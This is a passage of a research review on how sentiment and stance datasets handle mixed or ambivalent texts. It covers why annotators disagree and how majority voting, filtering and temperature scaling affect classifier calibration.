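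This works well for product reviews, because it replaces a vague "conflict" with more specific information. It can't help when someone has mixed feelings about a single attribute. It is also harder to apply to politics, because a voter has to accept or reject a congestion charge as a whole, whereas a diner can praise the food and criticise the portions.

Other researchers used a mixed label for whole tweets. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, had five people label each of 7,026 tweets as objective, positive, negative or complicated. They advised annotators to choose "complicated" for tweets that were ambiguous, mixed or open to both a positive and a negative reading, so the label covered unclear texts as well as ambivalent authors. A majority chose it for only 62 tweets (0.9%), and at least four of the five chose it for 13.

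Almost all of those 13 tweets clearly expressed mixed feelings. The only one on which all the annotators agreed complained that the iPhone 6s was big and hard to use, "but I still like it". Annotators can evidently agree that a text is mixed when its author spells out both sides. They were much less consistent about other kinds of ambiguity, and 553 tweets had no majority label.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues then combined the 62 "complicated" tweets with the 553 disputed ones and trained a simple classifier to recognise them. It found 14% of the combined class, and only a fifth of the tweets it assigned to the class belonged there. A model from 2018 is poor evidence of what current ones could do. The class was also hard to learn, since a few clearly mixed tweets were outnumbered by tweets that people had disagreed about for many different reasons.

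The researchers had also tried using "complicated" tweets in the test that annotators had to pass before starting work. Good annotators protested, so the researchers limited the test to the other three labels. Even when a dataset has a mixed label, later filtering can remove texts. STS-Gold, a Twitter dataset from 2013, had such a label but dropped 794 of its original 3,000 tweets because the annotators were not unanimous.

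Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) also offered a mixed option in *DynaSent*, but for a different reason, which was to get a cleaner neutral class. Many older datasets had treated three-star reviews as neutral, which put reviewers with no strong feelings together with reviewers who had loved one thing and hated another. *DynaSent* gave five annotators per sentence the choice of positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed, and reserved "mixed" for sentences with "no clear overall sentiment". Under that rule, the iPhone owner who still likes the phone might count as positive.

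Three of the five annotators chose "mixed" for "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", and the other two chose "negative". But the benchmark's classification task has only three labels, which don't include "mixed". Potts and colleagues released all five answers for each sentence, so the "mixed" answers are still available.

### Mixed labels in African-language data

Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on how well annotators agree about mixed texts, in *NaijaSenti*. They collected roughly 30,000 tweets in each of four Nigerian languages, with three annotators for each language. The annotators labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They used "indeterminate" for tweets that were in another language or whose class they could only guess. Separating "mixed" from "indeterminate" avoided the main problem with "complicated".

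The table gives the size of the mixed class and the agreement on two of the labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Language | "Mixed" tweets | Share of all tweets | Agreement on "mixed" | Agreement on "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1,466 | 4.5% | 0.297 | 0.626 |
| Igbo | 19 | 0.07% | 0.020 | 0.542 |
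| Yorùbá | 622 | 2.0% | 0.242 | 0.626 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,696 | 5.7% | 0.130 | 0.347 |

The mixed class was almost 90 times as large in Pidgin as in Igbo under the same definition. Some of the gap may be real, since the tweets were different. But with only three annotators for each language, much of it could come from how each team understood the instructions. The size of a mixed class is therefore a poor measure of how common mixed attitudes are.

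Low agreement among annotators is a better reason to drop the mixed class. If one annotator calls a tweet mixed and two equally careful ones call it negative, a gold label of "mixed" is hard to defend. But the disagreement doesn't show that "negative" fully describes the author's attitude. Muhammad and colleagues note that some annotators labeled mixed tweets positive or negative, and that mixed sentiment is clearer in reviews than on social media.

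They also produced a version with only the positive, negative and neutral labels, discarding tweets that had fewer than two of those labels. If two annotators had chosen "positive" and the third had chosen "mixed", the researchers changed the third answer to "positive". Agreement rose in all four languages, in Hausa from 0.487 to 0.607. Part of that increase came from replacing the answers of annotators who had seen a mixed attitude and had not changed their minds.

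More recent work has continued the practice. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, used the same five labels for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The researchers left mixed tweets, indeterminate tweets and those for which all three annotators chose different labels out of the classification data. Together, these made up less than 3%.

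Their study also gives a reason to be careful about using agreement as a filter, since a tweet may fail an agreement test for reasons unrelated to its author's attitude. When all three annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98 on a related measure. When more than a day separated them, it was 0.65. The researchers found little connection with the length of the tweet, and suggest that tiredness and scheduling were partly responsible.

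### Stance datasets since 2016

Sakketou, Lahnala and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating User Radicalization*, labelled 3,526 Reddit posts for the direction and strength of the author's stance. They left out a neutral label because annotators had confused it with "stance not inferrable" in an early round. They called a post "undecided" when the votes were evenly split between favour, against and not inferrable, and they excluded these posts from their five-class test.

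Unlike most stance datasets, the one by Sakketou and colleagues has several posts by the same author. One person wrote that the only concern of "pro-lifers" was to stop the killing of unborn babies, and the post was labelled strongly against abortion. The same person wrote elsewhere that they could consider an abortion to save a woman's life, and that post was labelled weakly in favour. The labels make this look like a change of mind, but it could equally be a stable position that opposes abortion with an exception. Sakketou and colleagues ask whether such shifts are real, random or the result of noisy annotation. A label for each post can't settle the question, because it doesn't record the conditions the author attached.

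The Arabic dataset *Mawqif-XT*, from August 2026, is a good example of current practice. It has 996 tweets and three labels. The label is "favor" if the author expresses or reveals support for the target, "against" if the author expresses or reveals opposition, and "none" if the tweet is irrelevant or contains no evidence of either. Taken literally, these definitions make both "favor" and "against" correct for an ambivalent tweet and rule out "none". But the annotators, or the fourth person who settled their disagreements, had to choose one label.

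Annotators agreed moderately on stance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.564. About 66% of the disagreements were between "none" and one of the sides. Many of these could be over tweets that only hint at a stance, and some could be over mixed tweets, where one annotator notices a leaning and another thinks the two sides cancel out. As in 2016, the main score for *Mawqif-XT* is the average of the F1 scores for "favor" and "against", without the F1 score for "none".

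Some recent work includes mixed attitudes, such as the German parliamentary study, which has a "mixed stance" label. Such a label suits parliamentary speeches better than tweets because a speaker has time to set out both sides.

Another approach replaces the labels with scales. Abdulmumin and colleagues mention DimStance, a multilingual dataset from 2026 that describes stance by its valence, from negative to positive, and its arousal, from calm to agitated. A torn author and an indifferent one could both score near the middle for valence, but the torn author might score higher for arousal. Someone who calmly weighed three benefits against three drawbacks would still be hard to tell from someone who didn't care.

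## When annotators disagree about an author's stance, what are they disagreeing about?

Dataset builders have usually treated disagreement between annotators as a fault, and have either settled it by a vote or removed the text. That makes sense if one annotator has misread the author. But annotators can also agree that an author has a mixed attitude and disagree only about which label best sums it up, in which case a vote hides the ambivalence they all noticed.

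### Perception and projection

Zhang (2026) argues in *Stance Labels Fail When They Matter Most* that this is common when a target has several parts. Zhang's main example is the carbon-tax opponent who accepts climate science.

Zhang divides labelling into two steps, perception and projection. In perception, the annotator scores the author's attitude to each aspect of the target, giving a list (d₁, …, dₖ). In projection, the annotator combines these scores into one label, giving some aspects more weight than others. Suppose two annotators both score the carbon-tax sentence +2 for accepting the science and −2 for supporting policy. If one gives the science 70% of the weight, the total is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8, and the label is "favour". If the other gives policy 70%, the total is −0.8 and the label is "against".

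The weights make no difference when every score has the same sign, so the theory predicts that annotators will agree on labels for texts whose aspects align. When the aspects conflict, annotators should agree less often on labels but about as often on aspects.

Zhang tested this in a pilot study of 60 tweets about climate change from the SemEval-2016 contest. The language model GPT-4o had given half of them the same label as the dataset, which Zhang took as a sign that their aspects aligned. It had labelled the other half differently from the dataset. Three graduate students gave each tweet an overall label and scored it from −2 to +2 on four aspects: the facts, their severity, policy and priority. The table shows the students' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

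| Tweets | Overall label | Average of the four aspects | Policy aspect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matched the gold label | 0.307 | 0.082 | 0.256 |
| GPT-4o did not match it | 0.085 | 0.334 | 0.572 |

The pattern reverses as predicted, but GPT-4o's errors only roughly indicate which tweets have conflicting aspects. Zhang acknowledges that sarcasm may have caused some of them. The figure of 0.082 also fits the theory poorly, since people who perceive aspects in the same way should agree on them in easy tweets too. Zhang suggests that scoring four aspects is unnecessary work when the stance is obvious, and that some aspects were poorly defined.

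Zhang also suggests that the tweets the SemEval organisers threw out for low agreement were probably the ones with conflicting aspects. The pilot can't show this, because it used only tweets the organisers had kept.

### Limits of the pilot study

Zhang expects projection to cause more trouble with some targets than with others. A person's views of a politician tend to be consistent with one another, whereas their views on climate science and climate policy can easily conflict. Zhang cites a stance detection system whose F1 score improved by 9.4 points for climate change but only 1.7 for Donald Trump when it split labels into finer categories. Those figures measure a model's performance, not agreement among annotators. The pilot provides no comparison between targets, because climate change was the only one it covered.

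The pilot's comparison between aspects and labels was also uneven. Annotators could mark an aspect as not applicable, and Zhang left those answers out when calculating aspect agreement. Every tweet needed an overall label, even if it was only "neither". Suppose 10 of the 30 tweets that GPT-4o got wrong say plainly what their authors think of a carbon tax. Annotators would score policy for those 10 and skip the rest, but would have to choose an overall label for all 30. A fairer test would compare the two kinds of agreement on the same 10 tweets. The alpha for aspects also gives small differences in score less weight than large ones, while the alpha for labels weights all disagreements equally, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

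In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) had annotators record how confident they were in each label. When both annotators of a tweet were very confident, they agreed almost every time, whatever the target. For 61% of tweets about COVID-19 lockdowns, neither annotator was very confident, and alpha for those tweets was 0.40. Leaving out texts with little information about a question can therefore raise agreement sharply, even if nobody is weighing one aspect against another.

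The option to skip an aspect can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also had it for the easy tweets, where they agreed less on aspects than on labels.

There are other reasons for caution. Annotators may agree on an aspect because it is easy to spot in the wording, as Zhang suggests for policy, which tweets mention in phrases such as "carbon tax". High agreement on aspects also doesn't show that annotators normally choose a label by judging each aspect and adding up the results. It would help to know whether each annotator weights the aspects the same way from one tweet to the next. With only three annotators and 30 tweets in each group, one person with an unusual idea of "neither" could lower the label agreement considerably.

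The annotators also differed somewhat in how they perceived the harder tweets. Their average alpha for aspects was low, at 0.334, and for priority it was only 0.069. Policy, at 0.572, gives the theory its best support. Zhang presents the pilot as initial evidence. The results are consistent with projection causing some of the disagreement and differences in perception causing some of the rest.

### Asking annotators to weigh the two sides

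An experiment on sentiment gives projection some independent support, though that was not its purpose. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues (2025) tested whether better instructions would make annotators more consistent. They had crowdworkers write 252 sentences that were hard to label for particular reasons, such as sarcasm or opposite feelings about two things. Two groups of 53 people then labelled each sentence positive, negative, mixed or neutral.

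One group of annotators had a few lines of instructions, with "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude" as an example of "mixed". The other had detailed guidance on nine kinds of difficult sentence. This guidance told them to choose "mixed" only if the two sides were equally strong, so excellent food with slow service would count as positive.

The detailed guidance lowered agreement, with an alpha of 0.50 compared with 0.59 for the short instructions. The gap was widest for sentences with two targets or two people's opinions. For both types, alpha was just under 0.40 with the detailed guidance and above 0.60 with the short instructions. Annotators given the detailed guidance said they struggled to judge which side was stronger, and one asked, "does bored trump like?"

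This looks very much like a problem with projection. Nearly anyone can see that a sentence praises the food and criticises the waiter, but people agree less when they have to decide which matters more. Äyräväinen and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference probably came from the instructions, though weighing may not fully explain it. The detailed guidance was long, and some participants ignored the rule about strength, so part of the disagreement may have been between those who followed that rule and those who didn't.

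Annotators given detailed guidance agreed less, but their answers were better by the researchers' own standard. For sentences with two targets, the majority label matched the intended one 64% of the time with detailed guidance and 50% without it. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had based the intended labels on the detailed rules, but it shows that researchers can raise agreement in a dataset by asking annotators an easier question.

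Annotators were also inconsistent with themselves. When they labelled 72 of the sentences again a week later, those with detailed guidance gave the same answer 77% of the time and those with short instructions 80%. Some of the disagreement between annotators therefore reflects this inconsistency rather than a difference of perspective.

### Missing context

Annotators may also disagree because they know too little about the author. *ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 562 tweets from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Crowdworkers saw each tweet in one of six forms: alone, with part of the author's profile, with the full profile, with the author's two previous tweets, with the author's two previous political tweets, or with the party on the author's voter registration. At least three people labelled each tweet in each form.

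On average, between 82% and 88% of the people who saw the same form chose the majority label. But the six majority labels for a tweet all matched in only 43% of cases. Groups of annotators with different information can therefore disagree with each other even when each group is nearly unanimous.

Before a debate, one author tweeted that they hoped to hear "an adult conversation". Someone from either camp could have written this, but the author's profile mentioned enjoying Hillary Clinton and progressive politics. The researchers built a statistical model to estimate how each kind of context distorted the labels. By its estimate, even a perfect annotator who saw only the tweet would label a Trump supporter "neutral" about 35% of the time.

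The author's party was too strong a clue and caused the opposite error. Annotators who saw it often chose a side when the model judged that "neutral" was correct. The researchers read 90 of the disputed tweets and found that these annotators had often relied on the party and paid too little attention to the text. Language models might make the same mistake even if they aren't told the party. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could reliably work out users' politics from posts on Debate.org and Reddit, even when the discussion wasn't explicitly political.

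*ConStance* explains a good deal of disagreement about authors with firm views, but its design was poorly suited to ambivalent ones. It treated each author's stance as stable and counted opposition to Trump as support for Clinton. A voter who disliked both candidates, or who admired and distrusted the same one, had no accurate label, however much the annotators knew about that voter.

A statement that is clear in context can be unclear on its own. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, took 2,050 statements from news articles and left out the words identifying whose opinion each was. Eight people judged whether each statement expressed the view that global warming is a serious concern. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds, and most disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the sides.

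Annotators gave the sentence "The global warming debate is over" all three labels. A campaigner might say it to mean that the science is settled, and a sceptic to mean that the alarm has passed. Luo and colleagues point out that the stance depends on who is speaking and what they are replying to. Either speaker could have a clear view, so the annotators' disagreement is not evidence of ambivalence.

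Eight judgements also make such splits easier to detect. Suppose five in eight readers would choose "agree" for a statement and the rest "disagree". Three readers chosen at random would be unanimous about 30% of the time, and their majority would be on the less popular side about 32% of the time. Most stance datasets with three annotators must therefore contain some texts that look settled only because of who happened to label them.

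### The annotators' own politics and knowledge

If annotators project their own views onto authors, their disagreements could reflect those views more than the text. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose truth is it anyway?* with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read statements attributed either to a named party or to "X". They judged whether the party was for something, was against it or had taken no stance, or said they didn't know.

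Some statements were clear, such as that immigration should be made more difficult. Others raised the same issues without giving a direction, such as that policy on carbon emissions should be implemented "differently". Participants nearly always read the clear statements as the researchers intended. About 85% inferred a stance from the vague ones when they saw the party's name, and about 80% did when they saw only "X".

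Most people took a vague statement as evidence of a position, although "no stance" was one of the available answers. This could help explain why annotators use neutral labels so inconsistently. Some infer a stance from a hint, while others want the author to commit to one.

Politics had less effect: overall, participants read a party's statements with practically the same accuracy however far their own ideology was from the party's. For vague statements, van der Velden and colleagues found some effects of ideology and political knowledge, but the size and even the direction of these effects varied with the country and with how the researchers defined a stance. They conclude that annotators' characteristics can interfere with their judgement, but the results support this for vague statements in some settings, not as a general rule.

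Luo and colleagues also found only a small effect. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to say that a statement presented global warming as a serious concern. An effect this small can't explain most of the disagreement in their data. But if every annotator on a team shared the same leaning, the team could agree on a slightly biased reading without anyone noticing.

### Do annotators recover what the author thinks?

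Researchers usually check a set of labels against other people's labels. In 150 of 160 comparisons in *Beyond Polarization*, the language model's labels matched the consensus of the other raters at least as closely as an individual rater's labels did. That is a good result, but it measures agreement among readers, who could all be wrong about the author. Checking whether they are wrong requires some report from the authors themselves.

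Joseph and colleagues had such reports for 1,129 Americans who answered surveys about Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines between April 2020 and February 2021 and volunteered their Twitter handles. Five of the researchers labelled 1,372 of these people's tweets without seeing the survey answers, then compared the results. They left out tweets for which either annotator had no confidence in the label.

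Some labels were much more reliable than others. Setting aside people with neutral survey answers, more than 90% of those labelled pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine or anti-lockdown had expressed the same stance in the survey. But about 30% of the people labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had expressed the opposite stance, as had about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump.

These rates depend on whom the researchers sampled. They chose roughly equal numbers of people with pro, anti and neutral survey answers, but 43% of all respondents were pro-vaccine and 14% were anti-vaccine. In a sample with those proportions, the share of pro-vaccine labels that the survey contradicted would drop from 30% to about 12%, while the error rate for anti-vaccine labels would rise from 10% to about 25%. Anyone using such labels to estimate public opinion would need to allow for this.

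Annotators identified close to 0% of the people with neutral survey answers on all four targets, and mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no sign of a stance. The survey's neutral category was itself a mixture, so this result doesn't show that annotators missed a large group of ambivalent people. For vaccines, the category included everyone who was "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely" to have one. For lockdowns, the researchers averaged answers to four questions, each scored from 1 to 4. A person who mildly approved of all four restrictions counted as neutral, and so did one who strongly approved of two and strongly disapproved of the others. Averaging puts several attitudes into one category, much as an annotator does when choosing a label.

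Some of the mismatches arose because people changed their minds. Most of the vaccine tweets were about people getting their injections, and some of those who wrote them had been reluctant when they answered the survey months earlier. To see whether time explained all the mismatches, the researchers compared people's answers in different rounds of the survey. Those answers matched each other more often than the tweets matched the survey, however long the gap, so something besides time must separate what people tweet from what they tell a survey.

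The researchers suspect that people tweet once they have made up their minds because Twitter discourages them from airing their doubts. When label and survey differed, the label was consistently more liberal. The researchers suggest that users may hold back some views on a left-leaning platform. The annotators were five academics working on the same project, so a shared assumption about what people meant could also have contributed.

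The lockdown tweets showed mixed attitudes most clearly. About 6% mentioned homeschooling, and most of these were by exhausted parents, many of whom also thought lockdowns were necessary for public health. A sincere complaint about homeschooling can therefore be a poor guide to its author's position on lockdowns. Joseph and colleagues named such conflicting signals, and the complexity of the target, as main reasons why annotators disagreed.

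A survey answer is also an imperfect measure of what someone thinks. On Zaller and Feldman's account, an ambivalent person could express different stances in a tweet and a survey without any error or change of mind.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided the gap between tweet and survey by asking authors about the posts themselves, though they studied emotion, not stance. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, they collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who chose from a list of 27 emotions all those that each post expressed, or chose "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

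Neither the annotators nor the models did well. Averaged across the emotions, the majority vote of annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race had an F1 score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for annotators who differed on at least two of these. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.40.

The models did better because they found 50% of the emotions that authors had reported, compared with 29% for similar annotators and 24% for dissimilar ones. Only 36% to 38% of the emotions that each group named were correct. Voting may have lowered the human annotators' scores, because it would remove an emotion that only one reader in three noticed, even if the author had reported it. The models tended to agree with one another more, so voting would have removed fewer of their answers.

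Identifying a stance should be easier than choosing among 28 options, and the models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would identify a stance. But the study shows that agreement with other readers can't substitute for agreement with the author.

### Which disagreements point to an ambivalent author?

Disagreement among annotators is weak evidence that an author is ambivalent until researchers know something about why the annotators disagreed. The table lists patterns a researcher could look for.

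| Pattern | Likely cause | Evidence that the author is ambivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators see the same good and bad points in one indivisible target, but choose different labels | They weigh the two sides differently | Strong |
| They agree about each part of the target, and each part gets a firm label of its own | The target is too broad | Weak |
| They split between "none" and one side | They differ over how much a hint should count | Weak, unless the text gives reasons on both sides |
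| They agree on one side once they see more of the author's posts | The text was unclear | None, and some evidence against |
| They divide according to their own politics or knowledge | They fill gaps with their own assumptions | None |
| They change their own answers a week later | The choice was close, or they weren't paying attention | Little |

Projection can occur when an author is ambivalent, like the parent in the congestion-charge example, or when an author has firm views on separate questions, like the carbon-tax opponent. Zhang's results therefore don't measure how many authors are ambivalent.

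Researchers have traced disagreement between annotators both to ambivalence and to other causes. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), three social scientists labelled 644 segments of dialogue as positive, neutral or negative. The paper attributes most of the remaining disagreement to sarcastic or ambivalent statements and to specialist jargon. In *Mawqif-XT*, many disagreements were between annotators who chose "none" and annotators who chose a side. This fits the Dutch and American finding that people differ over whether a vague statement expresses a stance at all.

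Agreement can also mislead. Three annotators who read only the parent's complaint about the shop would probably all choose "against" and miss the gratitude. But when a text does contain both sides, letting annotators answer "both" is an easy way to test what they disagree about. If they split between "favour" and "against" when forced to choose, but agree on "both" when they can, they disagreed about the label and not about the author.

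## Does training on single gold answers make a classifier overconfident?

Whether training on single gold labels makes a classifier overconfident depends on how researchers choose the labels, which don't record disagreement among annotators. If they use the answer of one annotator picked at random, training pushes the classifier towards a probability that matches the share of annotators who would choose that answer. If they use a majority vote, it pushes the classifier towards a higher probability for the majority label, and discarding disputed texts raises that probability further.

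### One randomly chosen label per text

Classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss. If a classifier gives the gold label a probability of p, its loss for that text is −log p. The loss is 0 at a probability of 100%, 0.51 at 60% and 2.30 at 10%, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Suppose 60% of annotators would label a text "favour" and 40% "against", and the researchers ask just one of them. If the classifier gives "favour" a probability of p, its average loss is

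−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.67 when it is 0.6, 0.98 when it is 0.9 and 1.85 when it is 0.99. Its derivative, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero at the minimum, where p = 0.6, the share of annotators who would choose "favour".

The same holds for any number of options. If πₖ is the share of annotators who would choose option k, and fₖ is the classifier's probability for it, the average loss is

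−Σ πₖ log fₖ = −Σ πₖ log πₖ + Σ πₖ log(πₖ/fₖ)

The first term on the right depends only on the annotators. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The classifier therefore minimises its loss by outputting the annotator distribution, even though each text has only one label. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. A reward for right answers alone lacks this property, because the classifier maximises it by always giving the most likely answer.

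This result concerns averages. A dataset normally contains each text once, so the classifier has to learn the 60% from similar texts with different labels. A large network that goes through a small dataset many times may instead memorise each label and raise the probability it gives that label towards 100%. The resulting overconfidence comes from memorisation, which can happen however the researchers chose the label.

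### What majority voting adds

Now suppose the researchers ask five annotators and keep the majority label. If a share q of all annotators would choose "favour", and an odd number m of them vote independently, the chance that "favour" wins is

Σ C(m, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than m/2

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick j annotators out of m. With q = 0.6 and five votes, the chances of three, four and five votes for "favour" are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. Log loss is now lowest when the classifier gives "favour" a probability of 68%, although only 60% of annotators would choose that label. The table shows how this probability grows with more votes.

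| Annotators who would choose "favour" | One label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

When annotators are evenly split between two readings, majority voting keeps the labels evenly split, because chance decides which reading wins. Voting exaggerates any lean toward one reading, and that reading becomes almost certain to win as the number of votes increases. Researchers who hire more annotators get more consistent labels, but if they publish only the majority label, readers can learn less from it about how divided the annotators were.

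Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a more general version for classifiers that compute a score from a text's features and convert it into a probability. They assume that there are two options and that annotators judge independently from the same features. In the simplest case, where the annotators' probabilities depend on scores in the same way as the classifier's, fitting the classifier to every individual label recovers the annotators' probabilities. Fitting it to majority labels finds the right boundary between the two options, but makes the scores too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators, so quadrupling the number of annotators roughly doubles the scores.

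They tested this on photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 108 images and 39 labels for each. Classifiers trained on all the labels were more accurate than those trained on majority labels, and the probabilities they gave each species were closer to the share of annotators who chose it. The same was true of 441 images from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each. No more than 90% of people agreed on any of these 441 images. Across the whole of CIFAR-10H, where over 80% of images had a unanimous label, training on all the labels made little difference.

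Cheng and colleagues also found an advantage to voting. When the classifier's formula for turning scores into probabilities doesn't match how annotators behave, the boundary learned from majority labels keeps improving as more people vote, but the one learned from all the labels stops improving. Voting can therefore help a classifier choose the right label while making its probabilities worse.

Whether the extra confidence is a mistake depends on why the annotators disagree. If the text is clear and annotators occasionally make independent mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel out, and the majority label is more reliable than any one annotator's. A classifier that assigns 85% probability to the majority label may then be closer to the truth about the author's stance than one that assigns 60%.

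This doesn't work for the plea to turn up at the town hall, because all 25 annotators would be guessing from the same few words. If 60% of such pleas come from supporters of the charge, the right probability for "favour" is 60% however many people vote. For the parent who is grateful for the charge and also hates it, neither "favour" nor "against" is a full answer at any level of confidence.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states that for vote shares to be calibrated in this sense, an option with 60% of the votes would have to be correct 60% of the time. Checking this requires the right answers, and for stance this means asking the authors, which researchers have seldom done.

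### What filtering adds

Many researchers also discard texts on which annotators disagree too much. The SemEval-2016 threshold works out at five votes out of eight. Suppose there are only two options and 60% of annotators would choose "favour". The eight votes then have three possible outcomes:

| Votes | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least five for "favour" | 59% | Kept as "favour" |
| Four each | 23% | Dropped |
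| At least five for "against" | 17% | Kept as "against" |

Of the remaining texts, 77% are labelled "favour". If the researchers had settled ties by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 71%. Voting therefore adds 11 percentage points to the original 60%, and dropping ties adds another six. A text with an 80/20 split is dropped 5% of the time, and when kept, it is labelled "favour" 99% of the time.

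Stricter agreement rules discard more texts but don't necessarily exaggerate the split more. If three annotators vote and the researchers keep only unanimous texts, they discard 72% of the texts with a 60/40 split, and 77% of those they keep are labelled "favour".

Researchers can also filter the annotators. Mohammad and colleagues labelled about 5% of the SemEval items themselves and mixed them in with the rest. They immediately notified annotators who got one of these wrong, and barred anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 70%. This is a sensible defence against careless work, but if any of those items had two reasonable readings, it would also have trained or removed annotators who preferred the reading the researchers hadn't chosen, before any votes were counted.

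*Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion and excluded texts that remained ambiguous, such as those with contradictions or an unclear target. The stated aim of the exclusion was to stop difficult cases from artificially lowering the agreement score. If the test set is filtered the same way, it will contain few of the texts on which high confidence is least justified.

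The agreement figures for the SemEval tweets give a rough idea of how much disagreement the labels leave out. Measured against the annotators' agreement, a classifier that predicted every majority label with complete certainty would be overconfident by about 18 percentage points on the tweets the organisers kept and 27 on all the tweets. Real classifiers make mistakes and are less than certain, so their overconfidence could be larger or smaller.

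### Measuring and adjusting confidence

The usual measure of overconfidence is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a classifier's predictions into bins by the probability of its top label, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here N is the number of predictions and nᵦ the number in bin b. Suppose a classifier labels 60 posts with an average confidence of 90% and gets 80% of them right, and labels another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each difference, underconfidence raises the ECE too.

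ECE normally measures accuracy against the gold label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that ECE would therefore treat even a classifier that always reports the exact annotator distribution as badly calibrated. The classifier's top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% whenever people disagree.

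They showed this with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators had chosen items on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. The imaginary perfect classifier had an ECE of 0.25 on one part of the dataset, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task, scored better at 0.14. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that several refinements of ECE also need a true label for each item, so they have the same problem.

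A classifier trained on soft labels can look worse on expected calibration error (ECE) because its probabilities reflect disagreement among annotators. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a baseline model had an ECE of 0.061 when trained on single labels and 0.085 when trained on soft labels.

The most common way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017 after finding that modern neural networks were overconfident. A classifier computes a score zₖ for each label before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T:

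probability of label k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the scores for favour, against and neither are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 2 flattens them to 51%, 31% and 19%, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 87%, 12% and 2%. The order never changes, so the classifier chooses the same label. Researchers pick the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled texts kept out of training.

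If those labels are majority votes, they exaggerate how much annotators agree, and so will the corrected classifier. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But its average distance from the annotator distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Most of the mismatch with the annotators therefore remained, even though the problem looked almost solved by the standard measure.

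### Why majority labels give the wrong temperature

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain this failure with two propositions about temperature scaling.

The first argument is that fitting the temperature to majority labels makes it too low. It assumes a group of disputed texts with the same majority label, which only a share q of annotators would choose, and a classifier that already gives this label a probability above q. Since the majority label is always the same, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss on these texts. If researchers use the annotator distribution instead, the loss is lowest when the probability is about q, which requires a higher temperature. Clear texts also affect the final temperature, but the disputed texts push it down with majority labels and up with annotator distributions.

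This proof describes an extreme case because it treats the majority label as certain. If 70% of annotators would choose "favour", a majority of five would choose it only 84% of the time. A dataset with five annotators would therefore still favour a low temperature, but less strongly than in the proof.

The second proposition is that the error grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as annotators disagree more. Tao and colleagues define the error for a text as the gap between the classifier's confidence in its chosen label and the share of annotators who would choose that label. They measure disagreement by entropy, −Σ πₖ log πₖ, which is zero when annotators are unanimous and largest when they split evenly. They assume that the share falls as entropy rises and that the classifier's confidence stays about the same.

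The assumption about confidence is the weaker one. A good classifier should be less confident about disputed texts, and if its confidence fell quickly enough as disagreement rose, the error would not grow. But when they grouped items by entropy, the error after temperature scaling rose steadily with disagreement in each of three combinations of dataset and model.

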